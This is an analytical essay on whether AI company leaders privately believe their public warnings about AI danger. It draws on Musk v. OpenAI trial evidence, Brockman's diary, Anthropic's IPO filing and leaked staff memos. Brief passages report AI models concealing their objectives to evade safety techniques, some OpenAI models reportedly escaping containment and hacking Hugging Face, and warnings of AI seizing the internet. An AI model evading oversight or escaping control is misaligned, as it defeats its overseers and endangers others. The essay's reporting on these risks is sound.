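The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* reports that few people knew Brockman kept a private journal until January 2026, when Musk's lawyers revealed that they had hundreds of pages of it. Gonzalez Rogers quoted from the journal in the order that sent the case to trial. A diary is among the most private kinds of writing because its author isn't trying to impress other readers.

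In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk, Brockman wrote in his diary, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". That same month, he and Sutskever told Musk in an email that they were so eager to work with him that they would happily give up their equity. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. Brockman therefore disclosed to Musk some of the financial motive he recorded in his diary, but not the $1B figure.

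Brockman's entries from November are worse for him. Roytburg reports that Brockman and Altman assured Musk at a meeting on November 6 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Afterwards Brockman wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He did not want to say it because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) He added that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

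OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds that Musk cherry-picked snippets that tell "a very different story" in context. In its first example, a court filing described Musk as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic", but the fuller record of his 2017 remarks shows him discussing a change to a B corp or an ordinary corporation. This is a good point about Musk, but the example doesn't come from the diary's most awkward pages, and it doesn't explain what Brockman meant.

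More context helps Brockman a little. In a longer excerpt printed in *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, he adds that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman has since said that he was considering whether to push Musk off the board, which the founders never did. On this reading, he was persuading himself not to do something shabby. Even the line about the lie can be read as a moral objection to claiming a commitment the founders might not keep.

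But in the same excerpt he also admits that they were "still wanting to do the for profit just without him", and the surrounding text is unlikely to reverse that meaning. On January 31, 2018, less than three months after the meeting, he wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit", in an email that also mentioned a "very large appetite" among potential investors. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm the following year. The difference between what he wrote for himself and what he wrote to Musk is the clearest gap in the archive, and it concerns money and corporate structure.

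Musk's public and private statements on this subject also differ. In March 2023 he posted that he was "still confused" about how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million became a for-profit worth $30 billion. In private he had suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" in November 2015, and in December 2016 he told associates at his company Neuralink that the nonprofit might have been a mistake. In 2017 he had an adviser register a for-profit company for OpenAI. He had also given well under half of the $100 million he claimed.

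A remark by that adviser, Jared Birchall, shows why it matters who is speaking. In August 2018 Altman sent Musk a plan for raising money from investors, saying that he would probably take no equity and was "not doing this for the money anyway". Birchall told Zilis that such a plan was hard to reconcile with the "noble cause for humanity, not doing it to make money" narrative. Birchall managed Musk's family office and was mocking someone else's motives, so his remark is no evidence of what Altman privately believed, though a reader could easily mistake it for an insider's admission that the mission was a pose.

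The diary also contains little about Brockman's view of AI risk. Someone who misled a donor about a company's structure might also mislead the public about danger. Brockman's interest in a billion dollars gives him a motive to do so, but he could want the money and still be afraid of AI. He expresses no doubt about the danger in the published entries.

### Musk, the pause letter and xAI

In February 2023 Altman texted Musk that it hurt when Musk publicly attacked OpenAI. Musk apologized for causing hurt but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". The next month Musk signed an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk started xAI, his competing AI company, that same month.

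His private and public words match, but his conduct seems to contradict both. One explanation is that he didn't believe the letter and wanted his competitors to pause. He had very little to lose by signing it, because his own company had barely begun and had no training runs to pause. A six-month pause at OpenAI would have helped it catch up.

The other explanation is that Musk believed the letter but assumed that nobody would follow it. The founders reasoned similarly in 2015, when Altman told Musk that AI was coming anyway and that someone other than Google should build it. Musk funded OpenAI because he feared DeepMind, and he may have started another lab because he feared OpenAI. In that case he again acted on his belief, though people who fear an AI race may find the result discouraging.

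Musk's signature and his new company are weak evidence for either explanation, since a very rich man would be about as likely to sign the letter and start the company whether or not he was frightened. A message from that spring about why he signed would be far more informative. The nearest thing on The Verge's list is a text from May 2023, in which Musk worried that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would have "de facto control over AGI". Altman was among the recipients, so Musk was hardly speaking in confidence, and the text is another complaint about who would be in charge. If Musk let people read the letter without learning that he was starting a competitor, he concealed an interest they would have wanted to know about, but that would not show whether he was afraid.

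### What two hostile legal teams did not produce

In these emails and diaries, the founders' private statements differ from their public ones mainly on recruitment, corporate structure, money and control. They differ only slightly on the size of the danger, and mostly because the public statements understate it.

Lawyers on both sides of Musk's lawsuit had reason to look for private admissions that the founders' fears were fake. Musk said he had paid for a safe alternative to Google, and to prove fraud he had to show that someone lied to him when he donated. An email from Altman or Brockman saying that the safety talk was there to keep him happy would have helped his case more than anything in the diary about billions. OpenAI's lawyers had a similar incentive to find Musk admitting that his fears were a pose. Each side had read the other's emails, texts and, in one case, journal. No such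 admission appears in the emails that OpenAI published or in the exhibits listed up to May 1, and by May 11 a Bloomberg Law reporter had seen no smoking-gun document of any kind (*Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). Because both sides had the motive and the records to find an admission, its absence is fairly good evidence that the founders' fears were sincere.

This evidence is still not conclusive. The legal claims were about promises concerning a nonprofit, so the lawyers may have searched mainly for those, and more exhibits came out after the first week of trial. The founders also deliberately kept some things out of writing. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was happy to discuss fundraising and his "evolving hardware thoughts", but "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

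## Testimony under oath and statements with legal liability

Altman could keep a subject out of his emails, but in May 2026 he had to answer questions from Musk's lawyer under oath. Sworn testimony and regulatory filings are useful evidence because the law punishes lying in them. A witness who knowingly testifies falsely about something that matters to the case commits perjury, and investors can sue a company if the document offering them shares is misleading. Because the testimony and filings are public, they can't show what a speaker says to a small, trusted audience.

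A press interview carries much less legal risk than testimony under oath. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Dario Amodei answered the charge of alarmism by saying his concerns were genuine and that "we're calling it as best we can". An executive who was exaggerating would have said much the same, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The threat of punishment can raise the ratio by making an insincere speaker less willing to repeat the claim.

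The threat of legal penalties works best when someone could prove a statement false, as with Musk's claim to have given OpenAI about $100 million. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, a day-by-day account of the trial, reports that OpenAI's lawyer read to him from his September 2025 deposition (sworn pretrial testimony, recorded in a transcript). In it, Musk put his contribution at $38 million, and he conceded that the larger figure was a mistake. If he had kept claiming $100 million, bank records would have disproved it.

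There is no independent record of how afraid a person is, so proving that a witness lied about his fear would require evidence that he believed the opposite, such as an email. In a case with discovery, the other side's lawyers have already read his emails, so a witness who had privately mocked the danger would risk being caught if he claimed to fear it. If he had never written his doubts down, he could falsely claim to be afraid fairly safely.

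Lawyers prepare witnesses and help write companies' filings, so a cautious phrase may reflect a lawyer's judgment more than the speaker's belief. A witness also mostly answers the questions he is asked, and the jurors could decide Musk's two claims without forming any view of how dangerous AI was.

### What the witnesses said about danger

Both sides at the trial had reason to sound worried about AI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes the central dispute as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, and Altman argued that OpenAI had needed a for-profit structure to pay for safe and powerful AI. A witness who admitted he had never taken the danger seriously would have damaged his own side's case. The two men's statements of concern, even under oath, are therefore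 weak evidence that they were worried.

Musk gave the most alarming answer. When his own lawyer asked about the worst case, he said it was "that AI kills everyone". This was consistent with what he had said in public for years, but it also suited his lawsuit over a broken promise to develop AI safely. After the answer, the judge told him not to make such statements again, which is one reason the trial is a poor source for the founders' estimates of the danger.

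OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and then whether his own company, xAI, creates the same risk. He said yes to both. This is better evidence than his remark about everyone dying, because it weakened his complaint against OpenAI. But he would have looked ridiculous if he had exempted xAI, and "safety risk" can mean anything from bad medical advice to human extinction.

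Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained why he was leaving. Achiam recalled that Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he was "very worried" that someone else would get it and do the wrong thing. Achiam said that when he told Musk in front of the staff that racing was unsafe, Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". Brockman gave a similar account of Musk's departure, recalling that Musk said he would not work on safety because catching up was more important, and that "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose".

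Musk's public fear was probably real, although a critic could cite his dismissal of safety work when speaking to employees as evidence that it was fake. Achiam testified that Musk was hurrying because he feared what a rival would do, and Musk gave the same reason in his emails about DeepMind from the same period. Achiam and Brockman both had an interest in making Musk look reckless, and Achiam acknowledged under cross-examination that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. His testimony about Musk's fear is more credible because it went against that interest.

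The testimony is less helpful on whether Musk feared AI itself. Someone who thought AGI might kill everyone, no matter who built it, would have a strong reason to work on safety from the start. But he might still put that work off if he thought safety work at a losing lab would change nothing, which seems to be the point of the remark about sheep and wolves.

Achiam also said that in 2018 he and his colleagues didn't know whether a system left running overnight could become intelligent enough to crack encryption and take over the world, or whether that was science fiction. This fits the July 2017 email in which Sutskever imagined waking up to AGI after an overnight experiment. Speaking eight years later, Achiam could easily have claimed more foresight, but he claimed only that he had been unable to rule the danger out.

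Achiam also testified that at the next meeting Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave him a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Amodei had no company of his own to promote in 2018, and the joke was meant for colleagues. Achiam works for a competitor of Anthropic and had little reason to flatter Amodei, its chief executive. So the trophy is a small piece of evidence that Amodei cared about safety before he could profit from saying so. It doesn't show how great he thought the danger was, and he may have given it partly to please his colleagues.

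### Altman's honesty is a separate question

Much of Altman's cross-examination was about whether he tells the truth. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked if he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. Molo also asked if he was always truthful, and Altman admitted that at some points in his life he had not been (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

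Molo cited the testimony of four of Altman's former colleagues: Sutskever, the former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and the former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He said that Sutskever had told the board in November 2023 that Altman was consistently exhibiting a pattern of lying, and that McCauley had accused Altman of creating a "toxic culture of lying". Altman disputed Molo's characterization, asked to see the testimony, and said he was not aware of McCauley's accusation "in those words".

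Judge Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts. The same caution applies to anyone who quotes these exchanges, because Molo's job was to present the testimony as damagingly as he could. Even if his summaries were accurate, the accusations concern Altman's candor with his board and colleagues, and nobody in these exchanges says he privately thought AI was safe.

According to Molo, the four accused Altman of lying about OpenAI's safety processes, among other things. An executive who lies about safety processes usually makes his company look safer than it is, so the accusation suggests that Altman understated risk. An executive could also do both, for instance by alarming the public about future systems while reassuring the board about present ones, but proof that Altman had misled his board would not show that he had exaggerated to the public.

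Readers who distrust Altman should give less weight to his word on every subject. That includes his warnings, as evidence that he is afraid, and his charge that Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos was "fear-based marketing".

Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI. He recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. The 2017 emails support this account of the founders' worries, but the testimony isn't independent evidence, because by the time Altman took the stand he knew which emails the lawyers had and could fit his answers to them.

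Other testimony covered how OpenAI manages safety. Jeremy Kolter (KTVU's spelling), a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined the board in 2024, said about 200 people at the company worked on safety and that he had not seen OpenAI put profit first. His testimony is relevant to whether OpenAI takes precautions. A company might employ 200 people for this work because its leaders fear a catastrophe, but it would also need many of them to stop ordinary misuse and avoid lawsuits.

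### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's registration statement, also called an S-1, became public on October 26, 2026. A company files this document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. It contains the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, spent 38 pages on risks in a filing of more than 250.

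In the filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse or weaponize it, or if it operates with too much autonomy. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the company's description of how such a failure might begin. Anthropic says its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result".

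Two sentences in the filing bear most directly on whether the company believes AI poses an existential risk. In the first, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company says concerns about existential risk have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators ...". A company whose directors dismissed the risk of extinction could truthfully write that, because it reports only that some people are concerned. In the second, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company says in its own voice that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". Many people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely would agree with that too.

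One reading of the prospectus is that Anthropic must mean what it says, because investors can sue. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that for five years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, and that doing so helped to distinguish its brand. It contrasts this with a prospectus, where management is legally liable for what it tells people deciding whether to buy the stock. The warnings could put off some buyers. After a draft leaked in September, the investment researcher Trevor Noren said that small investors who were paying attention had "every reason to question that path" (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)).

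The warnings may instead be an easy way to protect against lawsuits. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors who lose money sue over dangers that a company hid or played down, but investors have much less reason to sue a company that was too gloomy and whose shares did well. Companies therefore face more legal risk for understating a danger than for overstating it, so legal liability is a poor safeguard against deliberate exaggeration.

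By 2026 Anthropic also had little choice but to mention the risk of an AI disaster in its prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September 2025 Amodei publicly put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. If the prospectus had left out the risk and a disaster had followed, investors' lawyers would have quoted him in court.

Anthropic's prospectus passed a hoop test by mentioning the risk, and the effect on belief can be estimated as it was for the nonprofit director's notes. Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings. A sincere company might include the risk in its prospectus with a probability of 0.95. For an insincere company whose chief executive had talked about the risk for years, the probability might be 0.85, because its lawyers would insist. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the reader's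 confidence rises only to 82 percent. If the prospectus had not mentioned the risk, the same assumptions would have reduced it to 57 percent.

The founders' letter in the filing is somewhat more informative. They write that they founded Anthropic "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". This is a claim about their own motives, and an old email showing that they started the company for other reasons would contradict it. Investors who lost money would have good reason to look for such an email. But the letter also promotes the company by presenting Anthropic as part of the remedy for the dangers.

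### Why the prospectus sounds calmer than Amodei

Amodei's public warnings are more specific than the prospectus. In September 2026 he warned that an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet, and that this might be only six to 12 months away. The nearest equivalent in the filing, as Mint quotes it, is that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". That warning has no date, and the filing's warning about existential risk uses "could", while Amodei gives a percentage.

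In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" because it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. A critic of Anthropic could instead conclude from the difference between the filing and Amodei's other statements that the prospectus is closer to what the company believes, and that Amodei exaggerates when his statements carry no legal liability.

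The difference is weak evidence for either view. Lawyers would probably remove a percentage or a date from a prospectus whether or not Amodei believed it, because investors could later hold the company to it. Before the filing came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the law firm working on the offering would word a warning that the company might end civilization. Also, Amodei gave his own opinion, while the prospectus is a statement by the company.

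Even Amodei's numbers are easy to compare wrongly. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Mint applies the 25 percent figure to a broader category that includes severe misuse and the destabilizing of social systems as well as existential threats. Someone could see a 25 percent chance of an outcome in that broader category and still think extinction much less likely.

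Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence against the charge that the company uses fear to sell, which critics call "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). If Anthropic thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, it would have a motive to emphasize it in an offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Instead, it put the warning among its risk factors, in more careful language than its chief executive uses on stage. The conventions of a prospectus could also explain that choice.

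The drafts might reveal more than the final text. Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* shows that the version leaked to reporters in September already included the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the company didn't add it at the last moment for the public. But whoever wrote that draft knew a version of it would be published. Emails in which executives and lawyers argued over the wording would be better evidence, as emails were for the British dossier on Iraq.

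### The FTC's demands

A government investigation could reveal some internal documents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to provide information, similar to subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking into possible consumer-protection violations, but declined to say more.

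According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, a person told Axios that the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, material about privacy policies, and some of the companies' marketing materials. The person also said the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives at both companies and to send demands to other organizations later. Companies usually give the FTC such documents in confidence, so the public may not see them unless the agency brings a case.

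Consumer-protection cases about safety mostly test whether a company made its product sound safer than it was. The Los Angeles Times column on Anthropic's prospectus reports that in 2011 the FTC accused Google of deceptively breaching consumers' privacy. In a second case, Google paid a civil penalty of $22.5 million, then a record, without admitting wrongdoing. Both cases concerned reassurances that users had relied on. If the FTC finds that OpenAI or Anthropic promised safeguards its own engineers knew were failing, it will have found that the company understated a danger rather than exaggerated one.

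The marketing materials are a possible exception. When a company says that a model is too dangerous to release, it is also telling customers that the model is very powerful. If its own tests showed otherwise, the company would have exaggerated both the danger and the product's capabilities, and a consumer-protection agency might take an interest in the claims about capabilities. An internal plan to promote a model by frightening people would be strong evidence for the accusation of fear-based marketing. Neither CBS News nor Engadget reports that the FTC is looking for such a plan.

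## Leaked memos and lobbying papers from AI company leaders

Journalists have obtained some AI company documents outside of lawsuits and investigations. A few are leaked messages from leaders to their staff, and others came from governments that the companies were lobbying. Unlike most of the founders' emails, they date from years when the companies had products to sell and rules to worry about. But the writers were usually trying to persuade their readers, so the documents are limited evidence of what the writers believed.

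### OpenAI's paper on the European AI Act

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper on the AI Act, then a draft European Union law. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the white paper and other documents that Time magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. Time published the white paper in full, so readers don't have to rely on selected quotations.

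The draft law imposed strict duties, such as transparency and human oversight, on AI systems it classed as "high risk". OpenAI wanted to keep its general-purpose systems out of that class. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, though it conceded that people could use the model's capabilities for high-risk purposes. It opposed an amendment covering systems whose output a person could mistake for human work, saying a rule on labeling AI content would be enough. It also asked for exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, and for permission to make safety updates without a potentially lengthy official assessment.

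OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put a smaller set of duties on "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. OpenAI told Time that it had supported the new category, so it didn't oppose every kind of regulation.

Meanwhile, Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In May 2023 he asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses. Later that month he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the European law and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, a warning he soon withdrew. By then the public knew he objected to the law but didn't know the details of the lobbying.

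This looks like an overstatement gap, because OpenAI sounded calmer with officials than its chief executive did in front of an audience. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI asks politicians to regulate it and boasts about its safety measures, then refuses when someone proposes to make those measures a legal minimum. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation, but a much weaker reason to think Altman's fears were fake, because OpenAI's statement to officials and Altman's public one don't meet the conditions for a sound comparison.

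OpenAI's white paper discussed GPT-3, while Altman's appeal to Congress was about the most powerful models. "High risk" was also a legal category that depended on how people used a system, so OpenAI wasn't estimating the chance of a catastrophe when it rejected the label. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the eight months between the two statements.

A company writing to a regulator also has a reason to sound less worried than it is, so OpenAI's calm paper could be the less candid of the two statements. According to the European Commission's record of a March 2023 meeting, OpenAI told officials that instructions to an AI could make it refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had already got around ChatGPT's refusals with carefully worded prompts. If OpenAI misled the officials, it understated a danger.

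### What opposition to a rule shows about belief in the danger

An executive can believe that AI could kill everyone in ten years and still oppose a rule meant to reduce that danger. The executive might think that enforcing the rule on low-risk systems would leave regulators less time for the dangerous ones, or might simply want lower legal costs this year.

Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to loosen the European law's demands on large AI providers, which suggests that a big provider would probably have opposed the high-risk label whatever its leaders thought about extinction. Suppose the probability of such lobbying is 0.7 if the leaders believe their warnings and 0.8 if they don't (invented figures, like those for the nonprofit director). The likelihood ratio is then 0.875, which would lower a reader's confidence in the leaders' sincerity only from 80 percent to 78 percent.

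The white paper is harder to reconcile with the accusation, made by LeCun and others, that OpenAI uses fear to achieve regulatory capture. In Brussels, OpenAI sought lighter rules for its own products by reassuring officials. A critic could reply that the lobbying would still have helped large companies. Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that apply AI to high-risk tasks, and those businesses are often smaller than the companies that build general-purpose systems. But the large companies would have gained this advantage without frightening anybody.

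Lobbying would be strong evidence of insincerity if a company opposed a rule that addressed the exact danger it had warned about and cost little to follow. For example, a company might say in public that its next model could help terrorists make a pandemic virus. Officials then propose a cheap test for that ability before release, and the company quietly tries to block the proposal without suggesting an alternative. If a company that believes its warning would do this with probability 0.1, and one that doesn't would do it with probability 0.5, confidence in the company's sincerity would fall from 80 percent to 44 percent.

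A company that fears AI should want some kind of protection, even if it dislikes the one on offer, so it matters whether the company suggests an alternative. OpenAI's record is mixed. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that the law would class too many systems as high risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like". The white paper three months later did contain proposals, but the ones Perrigo describes would mostly have loosened the law's requirements for OpenAI.

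A company's reasons for opposing a rule would be more informative than the fact that it opposed it. If an executive wrote in an internal email, "we can't accept this test, because it will show that the model is harmless," that would nearly prove the company was deliberately exaggerating the threat. A claim in a letter to officials that the model is harmless would be less reliable, since a company that did fear its model might lie to get it released.

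If Altman had secretly lobbied against the licensing agency he publicly asked Congress for, that would show he didn't want the agency. It would be only indirect evidence about whether he feared the systems the agency was supposed to license.

### Memos to thousands of employees

Many messages to staff have a large audience, even though they look more private than lobbying papers. In early 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 Anthropic employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He called OpenAI's Pentagon contract "80% safety theater" and accused the Trump administration of punishing Anthropic for a lack of political loyalty. The memo leaked, and Nolan (2026) reported on March 6 in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei had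 apologized for it.

A memo like this is only partly private, because any of 2,000 people can forward it to a reporter, and the head of a company that is constantly in the news must know that. That week, an internal OpenAI memo about its "rushed" Pentagon deal was also on social media while the company was still renegotiating the deal to prohibit the use of its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans (Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

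Leaders also write to staff to keep them. A researcher who worries about AI can work for a competitor, and one reason to stay at Anthropic is the belief that the competitor's safeguards are for show. Amodei would have had a reason to encourage that belief even if he privately thought the danger was small. His memo is therefore more like the director's fearful note to a donor than her note to a friend. Staff may also have reasons to go along with the official view. According to The Next Web (2020), for instance, OpenAI tied employees' pay to its charter, which sets out its mission.

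The apology is also weak evidence of what Amodei believed. When he made it, the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, investors were pushing for a truce, and he was trying to negotiate with a senior defense official. He had good reason to take back his insults whether or not he still meant them. The memo may well better reflect what he thought of OpenAI, but his low opinion of its safeguards doesn't show how dangerous he thought AI was.

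An earlier message from Amodei is more revealing because it contained unwelcome news. In a July 2025 Slack message obtained by WIRED, he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* points out that Amodei had argued in public that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". He told his staff that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

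His plan was inconsistent with what he had advocated. But he didn't tell his employees that the talk about authoritarian governments was overblown. He called the money for dictators "a real downside" and decided to accept it. Someone who had never cared about the issue might have written the same thing to calm employees who did, so the message is weak evidence of how worried he was. It is better evidence that he would compromise on a danger when the money was important enough. People often act against fears they really have, which is another reason not to infer too much from a company's lobbying.

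### Altman's offer to slow down

In September 2026, in the week that Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic, Altman spoke at a company-wide OpenAI meeting. People familiar with it said he told staff that OpenAI could potentially slow its development of the most advanced AI, perhaps together with other labs, though some might not agree (The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)). Two people who attended gave The Irish Times a slightly firmer version, in which he said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Neither outlet prints his exact words, so the difference may come from the witnesses.

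Altman's remarks to staff seem to have largely matched the company's public position. In July he said publicly that he had talked with White House officials about the "need" to pace AI development. On September 12, days after the staff meeting, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed with it. Altman also reportedly told staff he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were recognized safety standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had expressed the same hope in almost the same words in a recent post.

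With this audience, a speaker would be consistent in this way whether or not they were sincere. In late July more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, and several safety researchers had resigned in recent months. An executive who thought the alarm was excessive would still have had reason to promise caution. OpenAI would also lose nothing by making the offer if its rivals refused.

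The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A company that was serious about slowing down would need to ask this, but one that wanted an excuse to keep going might also ask, hoping the answer would be no.

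OpenAI also said it had slowed parts of its development and paused some internal training because of safety concerns. This is better evidence than the speech, because pausing sets a company back against its competitors. But OpenAI had disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Its leaders could have paused training to prevent another break-in without believing that AI might kill everyone.

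### Private criticism of a rival's warnings

On April 12, 2026, OpenAI executive Denise Dresser wrote a memo to colleagues about winning business customers. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that she accused Anthropic of building its narrative on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. According to The Decoder, she predicted that OpenAI's "positive message" would win over time.

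Dresser was describing a competitor and had no special knowledge of what Anthropic's leaders believed, so her remark isn't an insider's confession that the warnings about AI are a sales technique, though it could be mistaken for one out of context. She wasn't disowning anything OpenAI had said, and disliking a frightening sales pitch doesn't imply thinking that the danger is imaginary. Gizmodo remarks that OpenAI itself "hasn't exactly been immune to this type of posturing".

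The memo also resembled OpenAI's public statements. Altman made his remark about "fear-based marketing" the same month. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that the industry had to do a much better job of explaining why AI was "going to be really good" for people. He spoke after a violent attack that some people on social media had cheered.

Dresser's memo contains some evidence about whether fear attracts customers. She acknowledged that Anthropic had a significant lead among business customers, and Gizmodo reports that she attributed this to its advantage in coding. She had good reason to study why customers were choosing Anthropic, and if she thought warnings about extinction were winning contracts, a memo on how to compete would have been a natural place to mention it. But a manager trying to encourage her sales staff might not want to tell them that a competitor's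 pitch was working.

OpenAI had faced the same accusation years earlier. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". A year later the journalist Karen Hao profiled the company for MIT Technology Review after three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. She found a "misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates behind closed doors".

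The passage containing Hao's phrase is about OpenAI's secrecy, competitiveness and concern for its image, although the phrase alone sounds like a finding of insincerity. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, one reader agreed with the decision to hold GPT-2 back but complained that OpenAI had announced it with an air of "it's too dangerous and powerful to release". A company that cares a great deal about its image has a motive to make its model sound formidable. To show that OpenAI had done so dishonestly, a critic would need something like an email from that February in which its leaders told one another that GPT-2 was harmless.

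The equivalent today would be a memo in which the head of an AI company told colleagues that the company's public warnings were overstated. Neither Dresser's memo nor the quoted parts of Amodei's messages to his staff fit that description. Such a memo would be most damaging if it had gone to a few trusted people. If Altman had told a large group of frightened employees that the warnings were overstated, he might only have been trying to stop them from resigning.

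## What AI company staff say to one another and anonymously

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why in a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". In the passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately.

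Coxon alleged that the threat was understated in public compared with what was said in private, the opposite of what deliberate exaggeration would predict. He published no documents, so readers can only weigh his claim as testimony.

### Coxon's access and incentives

Zeteo reported that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He therefore knew people at both companies, and he didn't belong to a safety team, whose importance depends on AI being dangerous. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he gave no names, dates or wording for the private remarks. Nobody can check whether the executive who sounded sensible in an interview and frightened in private was talking about the same systems and years both times. Like Dearlove's remark about Washington, Coxon's claim is one man's summary of what other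 people thought.

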